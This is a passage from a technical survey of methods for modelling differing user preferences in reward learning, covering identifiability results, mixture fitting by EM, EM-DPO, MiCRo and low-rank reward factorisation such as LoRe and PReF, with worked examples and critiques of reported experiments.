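m ≥ 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1

answers per user, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

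| User types | Fewest answers with enough equations | Answers that are known to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 |

With three types and four questions, infinitely many sets of types fit the data equally well, even though there are 15 equations for 14 unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an example of this by Leo Goodman, in which the possible distributions form a set of only 13 dimensions.

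The number of questions needed grows slowly, but the theorem's assumptions are demanding. The number of types must be known, and all members of a type must have the same answer probabilities. If members of a type differ, their answers remain correlated within that type, and fitting the model may produce extra types to account for the correlation. Three shared questions also determine only how each type answers those questions, which gives three numbers per type, whereas a reward vector may have thousands of entries.

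### When each user sees different pairs

If users rarely see the same questions, there is no common table of answers to analyse. A reward that is linear in the embedding can connect them instead. Suppose a user with reward vector w answers two comparisons with embedding differences Δ and Δ′, and code each answer as +1 or −1. The average product of the two answers is

E[tanh(w·Δ/2) · tanh(w·Δ′/2)].

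Reversing the sign of w reverses the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. The contributions of users with opposite reward vectors therefore add up here, whereas they cancel in pooled comparisons. For each vector v, single answers determine the share of users with v minus the share with −v, and the products determine the sum of these shares. In the example about length, the difference is 40 percentage points. If the sum is 100%, the shares are 70% and 30%; if it is 40%, they are 40% and 0%.

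This works for any finite number of types. If two mixtures gave the same average products, subtracting one from the other would give

Σₖ dₖ tanh(vₖ·Δ/2) tanh(vₖ·Δ′/2) = 0,

where dₖ is the difference between the two mixtures in the combined share of vₖ and −vₖ. Hold Δ′ fixed at a value where none of the second factors is zero. What remains is the equation from the argument for pooled comparisons, which showed that every coefficient must be zero. Hence every dₖ is zero and the two mixtures are the same.

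Two linked comparisons per user are therefore enough in principle, even when types have exactly opposite preferences. This still assumes that the reward is exactly linear, that choices are exactly logistic, that the pairs of embedding differences cover an open region, and that the comparisons a user sees are unrelated to their type. The last assumption is easy to satisfy when a developer assigns prompts at random, but it can fail when users write their own. If people who like short answers mostly ask about programming, the model may represent a difference between topics as a difference between people, or the reverse.

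Shared questions require no assumption about the reward function but cover less of the embedding space than varied questions. If a dataset has both, researchers can use the shared questions to check the types they find with a linear model.

### Is a third response necessary?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that binary comparisons are not enough to learn different users' preferences and that users should choose among at least three responses. Their negative result assumes infinitely many users with linear rewards, each of whom makes one binary comparison. The proof uses two equally large groups of users with opposite reward vectors.

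The positive result also needs only one answer per user, but from a choice among three or more responses. User preferences can follow any distribution, not just a finite set of types, under these conditions:

- Each user's reward is a linear function of known features, and choices follow the logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options.
- The features of the responses vary over an open region that includes zero.
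- A user's reward vector is independent of the features they see.
- The moments of the distribution of reward vectors (its averages of powers) are finite and do not grow too fast. This holds for normal and uniform distributions, and for any finite set of types.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the theorem from econometrics, where Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved it in 2012. The proof recovers the moments from how choice probabilities change when features are close to zero. In a binary comparison, the logistic function minus one half is odd, so its even derivatives at zero vanish. Only odd moments, such as the average reward vector, can therefore be recovered, and these are all zero when users split into two equally large camps with opposite reward vectors.

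A third response removes the symmetry. Suppose a user gives two responses the same reward and the remaining one a reward higher by t. They choose that one with probability

eᵗ/(eᵗ + 2) = σ(t − log 2).

The constant log 2 has the same effect as the shared position bias in the earlier example, except that its size is known. All derivatives at t = 0 are now non-zero, so the even moments can be recovered too. If half the users have t = 2 and half have t = −2, they choose the response 43% of the time, compared with 33% for users who choose at random.

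The paper's title calls ternary preferences a necessity, and its text extends the negative result to any finite number of binary answers per user. The proof covers only one answer per user, and the broader claim is false under the conditions above. Two comparisons from the same user are enough to distinguish the opposite camps from coin-flippers. More generally, single answers give the odd moments, and products of two answers from the same user give the even ones. Together these determine the distribution, as a choice among three responses does.

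Chidambaram and colleagues also give a positive result for many binary comparisons per user. If the embedding differences in a user's comparisons span the whole space, the log-odds of the user's choices determine their reward vector. Learning each user's reward vector is much harder than learning the distribution of preferences in the population. With 4,096 embedding coordinates, it takes at least 4,096 different comparisons from one person, and a single answer to each would not reveal the log-odds.

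| Data from each user | What is identifiable with a linear reward |
|---|---|
| One binary comparison | The types, if there are finitely many and no two are opposites |
| One choice among three responses | The distribution of reward vectors |
| Two linked binary comparisons | The distribution of reward vectors |
| Known choice probabilities for comparisons that span the embedding space | That user's own reward vector |

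They also tested binary and ternary choices on simulated users. They defined three personalities over five traits, two of them exact opposites, and had each user choose once between short self-descriptions. They fitted types with EM-DPO, which trains a separate language model for each type. Going from two options to three raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained with the true types reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap between the fitted models and these remained. The gains can't be credited entirely to identifiability, because a choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two.

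With a fixed set of responses, choices among three responses help even without a linear reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that two types are generically identifiable from pooled three-way choices when the set has at least four responses, compared with at least five for pooled pairwise choices.

### What rankings and larger samples guarantee

Rankings are another form of linked data, and the earlier result for eight responses is one case of a general bound. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* proves that k types are generically identifiable from full rankings of n responses if n is at least 6 and

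k ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. Six responses are enough for two types and ten for 24.

The proof uses Kruskal's condition. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the orders within separate groups of responses are independent given the user's type. Eight responses can be split into groups of three, three and two, which have 6, 6 and 2 possible orders. For six types, these groups have generic Kruskal ranks of 6, 6 and 2, which add up to the 14 that the condition requires.

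The paper also shows that strict identifiability fails for k types when there are 2k − 1 or fewer responses to rank. Gormley and Murphy had earlier fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Strict identifiability fails in that case, and the generic theorem doesn't apply because it needs at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore explain the votes equally well.

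Users do not need to rank every response for the types to be identified. Zhao and Xia show that, with two types and at least four responses, rankings of each user's top three are enough, as are top-two rankings combined with comparisons of every pair.

These theorems assume unlimited data. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, give a guarantee for finite samples when each observation contains several comparisons from one type. Their algorithm first uses tensor decomposition, a relative of the eigenvalue calculation above, to estimate each type's pairwise choice probabilities. It then computes the type's rewards from those probabilities with a method called RankCentrality. For r types and n responses, the required number of samples grows like

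r^3.5 · n³ · (log n)⁴.

Doubling the number of types multiplies this by about 11, and doubling the number of responses multiplies it by more than 8. The guarantee also requires the types to be sufficiently distinct and their number to be much smaller than n^(2/7), where n is the number of responses. For 100 responses, n^(2/7) is only 3.7. The guarantee applies when many users compare the same fixed set of responses, such as a list of films, but not when every prompt has new responses.

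*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) studies a setting in which, according to Zhang and colleagues, each user compares every pair of responses. For ten responses, that is 45 comparisons per user. With that much data, one can group similar users first and then fit a reward to each group.

A few comparisons per user may be enough to identify the types in a population but not to tell which type a particular user belongs to. Suppose two equally common types have reward differences of +2 and −2 on every question. Assigning each user by the majority of three answers misclassifies 4% of users. If the differences are only +0.5 and −0.5, it misclassifies 32%, and using nine answers lowers the error rate only to 22%.

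### What to collect

The easiest change is to keep a pseudonymous identifier for each user. Annotators usually make many comparisons anyway, so this needs no extra answers, but it creates a record of each person's opinions that the developer has to protect. Developers should also keep rankings and choices among three responses whole, because splitting them into unlinked pairs loses the information about which choices came from the same person.

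If everyone answers the same seven questions, that is enough for eight types to be generically identifiable. For users who make 50 comparisons each, the shared questions take up 14% of the comparisons. They should be questions on which the types are likely to differ, since a question that everyone answers alike does not help separate them. The remaining comparisons can use randomly assigned prompts to cover more of the embedding space.

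A modest number of repeated questions is enough to estimate average consistency, such as 1,000 repeats in a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, or 2% of the answers. Each repeat should come well after the original question and show the responses in the opposite order. A "no preference" button requires no extra answers but leaves fewer binary choices for training. Under the assumptions of Saravanan and colleagues, the lost choices would have been coin flips, but some users may also press the button to avoid a difficult decision.

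Adding a third response gives users 50% more text to read per choice. This is worthwhile mainly when users answer only once or when the developer can't store identifiers. When users already make several comparisons, linking their answers removes the same ambiguity without more reading.

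## Fitting a fixed number of user types

Expectation–maximisation (EM), the standard method for fitting mixtures, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. One step fits a logistic regression for each type, using the current estimate of which users belong to it. The other uses Bayes' rule and the fitted rewards to update the probability that each user belongs to each type.

### One round of EM

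For K types with linear rewards, the procedure is:

1. Choose K different reward vectors wₖ and give each type a share πₖ of 1/K.
2. For each user u, compute the probability of belonging to each type:

   γᵤₖ = πₖ ∏ᵢ σ(wₖ·Δᵤᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ ∏ᵢ σ(wⱼ·Δᵤᵢ).

3. Refit each wₖ by maximising Σᵤ γᵤₖ Σᵢ log σ(wₖ·Δᵤᵢ). This is logistic regression on everyone's comparisons, with user u's comparisons weighted by γᵤₖ.
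4. Set each πₖ to the average of γᵤₖ over all users.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

Suppose a user's three choices have probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under type A, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 under type B. The products are 0.336 for type A and 0.072 for type B. If the two types are equally common, the user belongs to type A with probability 0.336/0.408, or 0.82. The third choice makes no difference because both types make it equally often. With only the first choice, the probability would be 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

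In step 3, this user's comparisons count towards type A's reward with weight 0.82 and towards type B's with weight 0.18. If the only other user had a 0.30 probability of being type A, type A's new share would be 0.56.

EM can also run on pooled comparisons by treating each comparison as a separate user. The same three choices would then have separate probabilities of 0.67, 0.70 and 0.50 of coming from type A, rather than a combined probability of 0.82.

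The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. If Lₖ is the probability of a user's choices under type k, then for any probabilities γₖ that sum to one,

log Σₖ πₖLₖ ≥ Σₖ γₖ log(πₖLₖ/γₖ).

Step 2 sets the γₖ so that the two sides are equal. Steps 3 and 4 then raise the right side, so the left side must rise at least as much. This holds even if step 3 only improves the rewards a little, as a few gradient steps on a neural network would. But EM can still stop at a local peak or a saddle point.

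The starting rewards have to differ. If they are all the same, step 2 gives every user the same probabilities, step 3 gives every type the same new reward, and the types never separate.

### Assigning each user to one type

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) simplifies step 2. It assigns each user entirely to the type that makes their choices most probable, then trains each type's reward model only on that type's users. This is called hard assignment, whereas the procedure above uses soft assignment. The method needs linked comparisons because it sorts users.

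They tested it with annotators simulated by GPT-4, which followed prompts describing each group's preferences. Each of three datasets had 60 training users, split evenly between two groups. By the fourth iteration, the algorithm had put every user in the right cluster. This was an easy case, since the number of types was known, the groups were the same size and everyone in a group followed the same instructions.

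The baseline, a single reward model, predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were of equal size. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

Hard assignment exaggerates the differences between types when users have made few choices. Suppose two equally common types pick response A 80% and 20% of the time. If each user answers once, hard assignment puts everyone who picked A in one type and everyone else in the other. The fitted types then pick A 100% and 0% of the time. With three independent answers per user, the estimates are still too far apart, at 84% and 16%. Soft assignment can recover the true percentages from three answers per user, given enough users.

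*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise called leaky EM, which assigns each user to one type but also trains every type on all the other users, with a weight of 0.05. With 30 users, a type with two members has a total weight of 2 + 28 × 0.05 = 3.4, of which 41% comes from other users. For a type with 15 members, that share is 5%. The extra weight therefore stabilises small types and has little effect on large ones.

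Their data were linked, but the scripted users labelled short clips of a simulated robot's motion as good or bad instead of comparing them. There were 30 users with 50 labels each. They measured the clusters by silhouette score, which is higher when users' true preferences are close to those of their own cluster and far from those of the nearest other cluster. For five clusters, leaky EM scored 0.54, and the best baseline, which fitted each user separately before clustering them, scored 0.27. For two clusters, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62, so fitting users jointly mattered most when there were many clusters and few users in each.

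In all four simulated environments, switching from leaky to hard assignment lowered users' average satisfaction with the resulting robot behaviour by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues did not test the soft assignment used in ordinary EM, so it is unknown whether leaky assignment works better.

### A language model for each type

EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, uses soft assignment and trains a language model for each type instead of a reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons directly. DPO treats

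β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

as the reward of response y, where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before preference training and β is a constant. EM-DPO puts these rewards into step 2. Step 3 is then DPO with each user's comparisons weighted by γᵤₖ.

As written, the algorithm starts with K copies of the same model and equal shares. With exact updates, these copies would stay identical. In practice, the initial assignments come from K-means clustering, which gives the types different starting points.

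EM-DPO needs linked comparisons to sort users into types. Like the earlier result for two linked comparisons, it assumes that prompts are unrelated to user type, so step 2 can ignore the prompts.

In the main experiment, 1,500 simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions from international opinion polls, with answers drawn from their country's poll results. Each comparison paired the chosen answer with a randomly selected alternative. The baselines were a single DPO model for all users and a method that clustered users by K-means before running DPO on each cluster. Models trained with the true country labels showed what perfect clustering could achieve.

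| Accuracy | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| DPO with true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

EM-DPO beat the single model by half a percentage point on average. Even the true country labels added only one point, so this dataset left little room for any clustering method to help. The scoring also favoured methods with several models, because it used whichever model had the largest reward margin on each country's test data. EM-DPO had four models, while the appendix describes the K-means baseline as having two.

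EM-DPO did better on the reward margin itself, the average difference in reward between chosen and rejected answers. Its margins ranged from 0.85 to 1.62, larger than those of the models trained with true country labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found hidden structure within the countries, but their simulation has no hidden groups within a country, because everyone there draws answers from the same distribution. More likely, the models became more confident, which increases the margin without necessarily ranking more pairs correctly.

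### Shares that depend on the prompt

MiCRo, the 2025 method of Shen and colleagues, works with pooled comparisons. It replaces the fixed shares πₖ with weights fₖ(x) that a small network, the router, computes from the prompt. The probability of a choice is

Σₖ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x,A) − rₖ(x,B)).

The reward functions rₖ are linear heads on one frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. Gradient descent trains the heads and the router together. This is close to EM because each comparison's gradient for head k is multiplied by γₖ from step 2.

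To stop one head from getting nearly all the weight, the training loss includes the term 0.5·Σₖ fₖ log fₖ, which is lowest when the weights are equal. With two heads, this term is 0.18 lower per comparison for equal weights than for a 90/10 split. That is a large difference, since random guessing has a loss of only 0.69 per comparison, so the fitted weights are poor estimates of how many people hold each preference. Letting the weights vary with the prompt also drops one of the assumptions behind the identifiability result for pooled comparisons.

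In a second stage, MiCRo learns which heads to use for a stated goal. Each training example adds a description of what the user wants, such as clear and easy instructions. The router then learns from target weights proportional to

fₖ · pₖ^(1/τ),

where pₖ is head k's probability for the observed choice. Take two heads with equal weights and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. With τ = 1, the first head's target is 0.67, just as in EM. But Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, which raises the probabilities to at least the thousandth power and puts practically all the weight on the first head. This amounts to hard assignment of each example, although the router can still learn intermediate weights by averaging over similar examples.

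The MiCRo experiments used HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, and RPR, which has nine criteria, including clarity and humour. The second stage used 50 examples per attribute. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a single reward and 76.0% for a mixture with fixed shares.

MiCRo's reported lead over a single reward is much larger on RPR, at 82.2% to 65.9%, partly because the single reward's training data excluded every pair on which all criteria agreed. On the same RPR test, single rewards scored 77.5% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 80.0% when trained on a large general dataset, while MiCRo scored about 81% with either training set. A realistic estimate of its advantage is therefore one to four percentage points. The fixed-share mixture is not a reliable baseline on RPR, because the paper reports the same nine scores for it under RPR training and HelpSteer2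 training, and one set is probably a copying error.

The router could perform poorly even when one of the heads was accurate. On creativity, the best head was right 90% of the time, but the router reached only 63% with 50 examples per criterion and 67% with 150, compared with 68% for the single reward. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated because Shen and colleagues picked the best of ten heads using the 72 test pairs themselves.

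### How many types, and how much they share

One way to choose the number of types is to fit the mixture to some users, compute the likelihood of other users' choices, and add types until this held-out likelihood stops improving. The likelihood on the training data can't show how many types to use, because adding a type never lowers its best achievable value. The new type can copy an existing one and split its users.

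Chidambaram and colleagues similarly used validation data to choose the number of types, but compared accuracy and reward margins. Accuracy showed no trend, while margins peaked or nearly levelled off at four types, so they chose four for both datasets. This matched the four countries in the opinion data, but the other dataset had three personalities. Their score again used the best model for each group, which can make an extra model look useful by chance.

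In MiCRo's tests on RPR, accuracy was lower with one or five heads and stable with more, although using more heads required more examples in the second stage. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

Their own ten RPR heads show why this makes sense, since they fell into roughly three distinct patterns. Six did well on creativity but were right at most 38% of the time on clarity and 34% on factual accuracy. Three had the opposite pattern, with at least 90% on clarity and factual accuracy but at most 33% on creativity. Only one head did well on both clarity and humour.

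There may also be no correct number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably vary continuously and treat types as an approximation. If preferences do vary continuously, the held-out likelihood can keep improving slowly as long as there is enough data to fit more types.

Separate models also use far more parameters than separate heads. EM-DPO's four types required four models with 7 billion parameters each. A linear head on a 4,096-dimensional embedding has only 4,096 parameters, so ten heads add about 41,000. However, heads on a frozen backbone can only separate preferences that depend on features already in the embedding. Separate models can learn new features, but a type with few users may not have enough data to train its own model.

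Sharing an encoder across users seems to help when each user provides few labels. Kim and colleagues trained one encoder on all users' clips without using the labels, froze it, and fitted small networks for each user type on top. Replacing this encoder with an ordinary network lowered average satisfaction in all four environments, by 0.01 to 0.12.

### One policy for all types

Sometimes a developer has to serve everyone with one language model, for instance because a new user's type is unknown. In that case, MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off type. At each training step, it finds the type with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise that reward.

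Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their max-min model with the original model on 50 prompts. On one dataset, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward learned from equally sized groups won 56.0% and 52.0%. On the other two datasets, the max-min model led by one to three points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so these leads are weak evidence. *MPO* (2025) says the method takes a lot of compute and can be unstable to train.

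The earlier objection to ranking by the worst-off type applies here, because adding a constant to one type's rewards can change which type is worst off. Suppose one policy gives types A and B rewards of 6 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 3. The max-min rule ranks the first policy higher. Adding 5 to all of type B's rewards changes no choice probability, but the rewards become 6 and 9 under the first policy and 9 and 8 under the second, so the rule ranks the second policy higher.

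EM-DPO avoids this by minimising the largest regret of any type, where regret is the gap between a type's reward and the reward it would get from its own best policy. If the best possible rewards in the original example are 10 for type A and 4 for type B, the regrets are 4 and 0 under the first policy and 1 and 1 under the second. The second policy has the smaller largest regret, whatever constants are added to each type's rewards. To find such a policy, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to the types with the most regret and retrains the model on the reweighted users.

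On the opinion data, this reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with a single DPO model to 1.73. On the personality data, it fell from 4.14 to 3.44. These regrets rely on the rewards implied by EM-DPO's own models, so they can't be used to check whether the types were right.

For a single policy, Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward over users, since any other weighted sum counts some people more than others. Once the types are known, this average is Σₖ πₖrₖ. In the example, equal shares again favour the second policy, by 6 to 5. If 90% of users are type B, the first policy wins by 4.2 to 3.6. Minimising the largest regret still selects the second policy, because that rule does not use the shares. Choosing between the two rules requires deciding how much to protect a small group, which we cannot learn from the comparisons.

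### Signs of a bad fit

One type can absorb nearly all the users, which shows up as a share close to 100%. If type A happens to start with a slightly better reward, it receives most of the weight in the first round, then fits better and receives still more in the next. Under hard assignment, a type that loses all its users has no data to recover from. MiCRo's extra loss term and the leak of Kim and colleagues both counteract this. A single dominant type may still be the right answer if it appears from many different starts and a second type does not improve predictions for held-out users.

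Different starts can also lead to different types. The numbering of the types is arbitrary, so a developer can match them across runs and then compare the likelihoods. If one run has a clearly higher likelihood, the others stopped at lower peaks. If several runs have almost the same likelihood but different types, the data are not enough to determine which is correct, and further restarts won't help. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM-DPO is sensitive to its start and suggest using demographic data or a language model's judgments as alternatives to K-means.

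Types may follow topics instead of preferences, as in the earlier example of users who mostly ask about programming. The K-means baseline for EM-DPO is prone to this because it groups users by the average embedding of the responses they preferred, and EM may not correct such clusters if it starts from them. If a user's prompts alone predict their type, the types may be following topics. Comparing the types on prompts that everyone has answered can show whether their preferences still differ. In MiCRo, the weights depend on the prompt by design, so its heads may represent different standards for different topics even if all users agree.

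Finally, types may differ only in how carefully people answer, like the earlier pair with reward vectors 2w and 0.5w. This shows up as vectors that point in nearly the same direction but differ in length, or as a vector close to zero. Kim and colleagues tested their method with noise that changed 16% or 28% of the labels, and it mostly kept its lead over the baselines. But they applied the same level of noise to every user, so the test does not show whether careless users would form a separate type. One remedy is to fit a separate consistency β for each user, so that differences in care don't require extra types.

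## Fitting shared reward directions with weights for each user

A mixture of user types can describe someone who falls between two types only by adding another type. The factor model instead lets users weigh the same K directions differently. User u's reward is

rᵤ(x,y) = φ(x,y)·V·aᵤ,

where V holds the directions and aᵤ the user's weights, as before.

Sharing directions greatly reduces the number of parameters. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, separate reward vectors for 643 users would take 2.6 million parameters. Five shared directions take 20,480, and the users' weights add 3,215.

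The directions still need a lot of data. Suppose N users each answer m different comparisons, and the exact choice probabilities are available. That gives Nm equations for K(d + N − K) unknowns, where d is the number of embedding coordinates. There are enough equations only if

N(m − K) ≥ K(d − K).

Fitting five shared directions requires at least 4,091 users with 10 comparisons each, or 1,364 users with 20 each. With K directions, a user who answers only K comparisons adds as many unknown weights as equations, so such users do not help to find the directions.

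Real datasets can fall far short of this. In the PRISM split that Bose and colleagues used to train LoRe, 643 users made an average of 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,470 in total. A single direction has more coordinates than that, so one reward vector can usually fit every training comparison perfectly. The learned directions then depend heavily on details of the fitting procedure, such as its penalties and when it stops.

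### LoRe: weights that sum to one

LoRe chooses V and the user weights to minimise

Σᵤ (1/nᵤ) Σᵢ −log σ(Δᵤᵢ·V·aᵤ), with all aᵤₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ aᵤₖ = 1,

where nᵤ is the number of comparisons from user u. Dividing by nᵤ gives every user the same influence, however many comparisons they made. The training works as follows:

1. Run every response through a frozen reward model and store its 4,096-dimensional embedding.
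2. Give each user K unrestricted numbers and convert them into weights with the softmax function, which divides each number's exponential by the sum of the exponentials. The numbers 1 and 0, for example, become the weights 0.73 and 0.27.
3. Adjust V and the weights by gradient descent.
4. Repeat this for different values of K between 2 and 50, and keep the one that best predicts a validation set.

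Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace V with a small neural network or fine-tune the reward model's earlier layers. The released code adds a penalty that is not in the published objective. This penalty was meant to pull the directions towards the pretrained model's reward vector, but Eldagla and colleagues found that the code used a column from one of the model's internal layers instead.

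Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, each user's reward vector is a weighted average of the directions. With two directions, all users' vectors lie on the line segment between them, and with three they lie in a triangle. This makes it awkward to represent differences in how consistently users answer. In the earlier example with directions (2, 0) and (0, 1), a user with equal weights has the reward vector (1, 0.5). A user with the same tastes who answers less consistently might have (0.5, 0.25), which is not on the segment. LoRe would need a third direction near zero to represent that user.

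Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,000 simulated users, each of whom weighted the scores of ten existing reward models and made 45 comparisons. When nearly every user followed one of the ten, LoRe predicted 94.3% of their choices on new prompts, compared with 86.3% for a single reward. With more evenly spread weights, the figures were 96.0% and 93.2%. The simulated weights were non-negative and summed to one, as LoRe requires, so the test could not measure how much that constraint reduces accuracy for users who don't fit it. It also did not check whether LoRe's directions matched the ten reward models. Eldagla and colleagues also found a preprocessing error in the released code, so the LoRe figures may be too high.

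*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps the same constraint on the weights but argues against treating each user's estimated weights as exact. Two users can have the same estimates even if one made four comparisons and the other four hundred.

### Reward Basis Decomposition: a shared term and a personal one

Eldagla and colleagues remove both constraints on the weights and split them into two parts, aᵤ = ā + δᵤ. The population term ā is the same for everyone, and δᵤ is user u's deviation from it. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) minimises

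−(1/n) Σᵤ Σᵢ log σ(Δᵤᵢ·V(ā + δᵤ)) + λ₁‖Vā‖² + λ₂(1/N) Σᵤ ‖Vδᵤ‖²,

where n is the total number of comparisons. In this objective every comparison counts equally, so a user with 90 comparisons has nine times the influence of a user with 10. The second penalty keeps users close to the population unless their choices give enough reason to move them away.

The predictions depend only on the sum ā + δᵤ. Adding a vector to ā and subtracting it from every δᵤ changes no choice probability, so the penalties alone determine the split. At their minimum,

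λ₁·Vā = λ₂ · (average of Vδᵤ over users).

With the settings Eldagla and colleagues selected for their main analysis, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 10, the population direction Vā is 99.9% of the average of the users' fitted reward vectors. If λ₂ were zero, moving the whole average into the personal terms would lower the total penalty, and the split between population and personal terms would lose its meaning.

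RBD fits V, ā and all the deviations together. Eldagla and colleagues scale the starting values so that the initial reward differences have a standard deviation of 1. Without this scaling, 4,096 coordinates can produce differences so large that the logistic function is almost flat and the gradients vanish. Changing the random start changed validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points between neighbouring penalty settings, so they compared all penalty settings from the same start.

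### PReF, reward features and PAL

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also allow signed weights, but their method, PReF, starts from a table of answers. The table has one row per user and one column per pair of responses, with 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. PReF then takes these steps:

1. Use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest table of rank K, to give each user and each pair a vector of K numbers.
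2. Train a neural network to predict the pairs' vectors from the text.
3. Adjust the network and the user vectors together to maximise the likelihood, with a penalty on the squared length of the user vectors.

The starting point matters because the likelihood depends on the product of two unknowns, the directions and the weights, and fitting both at once can give different solutions from different starting points. If the directions are fixed, finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression, which has no local maxima below the global one. When Shenfeld and colleagues replaced the SVD start with a random one, accuracy varied much more between runs, especially for new users. The SVD start is only approximate because the model implies that the matrix of log-odds, rather than the matrix of answers, has rank K.

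The table is useful only if several users judge the same pairs. PRISM does not have this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate the choices of 50 PRISM participants for each pair. The resulting 110,000 choices filled about 3% of the table. Their PRISM training results therefore concern simulated judgments, although the user descriptions came from real people.

They introduced the penalty partly because the scale of the factors is arbitrary, but the penalty alone does not fix the scale. Doubling the network's outputs and halving the user weights leaves every prediction unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter, so shrinking the weights and enlarging the outputs to match always improves the objective. Training stops after 500 or 1,000 steps, before the scale can change very much. The penalty did make results more consistent between runs.

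*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describes a similar division of labour, in which all raters share learned features and each has their own coefficients. Its main theoretical result concerns how many raters to recruit. For a fixed model, with m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap between the average loss on the data and in the population is, with 95% probability, at most

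(1/3m)·[g + √(g² + 18gm(s²/n + t²))], where g = ln 40.

Here s² is the average variance of the loss within a rater, t² is the variance of the average loss between raters, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With s² = 0.04, t² = 0.01 and a budget of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.043 for 100 raters, 0.011 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 10,000. More comparisons from the same raters cannot bring the bound to zero, because those raters may not represent everyone else.

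The bound, which describes how well a sample measures the loss of a given model, favours one comparison per rater. But learning the directions of a factor model takes more than K comparisons from each user, because K or fewer give too few equations to determine them. A developer who needs both to measure the loss and to learn the directions should recruit many users and ask each of them for more than K comparisons.

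In PAL, Chen and Rege (2024) represent each user by an ideal point, the response that user would like best, and the reward falls with distance from it. In the first of two versions that Bose and colleagues describe, the ideal point is Q·aᵤ, where the columns of Q are shared prototypes and the user's weights aᵤ are non-negative and sum to one. A learned function maps both the response and the ideal point into a new space, where PAL measures the distance between them.

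Without that mapping, the reward difference between responses A and B would be

2(φ_A − φ_B)·Q·aᵤ − (‖φ_A‖² − ‖φ_B‖²).

The first term is a factor model with V = 2Q, and the second is the same for all users. The second term lets the model represent a user who prefers a moderate amount of something. For example, if length is the only coordinate, a user whose ideal is 200 words prefers a 200-word answer to one of 100 or 400 words. A reward that is linear in length would always favour either the longest or the shortest answer.

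PAL's second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces distance with an inner product. Bose and colleagues show that these changes make this version a special case of their model, with basis functions that depend on both the prompt and the response.

| Method | What users share | Each user's weights |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Directions in a frozen embedding | Non-negative, sum to one |
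| RBD | Directions in a frozen embedding and a population term | Signed, with a penalty on deviations |
| PReF | A neural network with K outputs | Signed, with a penalty on their size |
| Reward features | Learned features | Coefficients of a linear combination |
| PAL | Prototype ideal points and a learned space | Non-negative, sum to one |

### Why the individual directions remain free

All these methods multiply shared quantities by user weights, so they have the ambiguity described at the start. For any invertible K×K matrix R, replacing V with VR and each user's weights aᵤ with R⁻¹aᵤ changes no prediction.

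Once the users' reward vectors are known, the only remaining ambiguity is the choice of an invertible K × K matrix R. Suppose two fits give every user the same reward vector, and the users' weights vary in all K dimensions. The directions in each fit must then span the same space as the users' reward vectors, so V′ = VR for some invertible R. The second fit's weights must be R⁻¹aᵤ to give the same reward vectors. The data can thus determine the span and each user's reward, but the K² entries of R remain free, which is 64 numbers for eight directions.

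Suppose the first fit has the directions v₁ and v₂, and the second has v₁ and v₁ + v₂. Three users' weights change as follows:

| User | Reward vector | Weights on v₁ and v₂ | Weights on v₁ and v₁ + v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | v₁ + v₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ben | 2v₁ + v₂ | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Carla | v₂ | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

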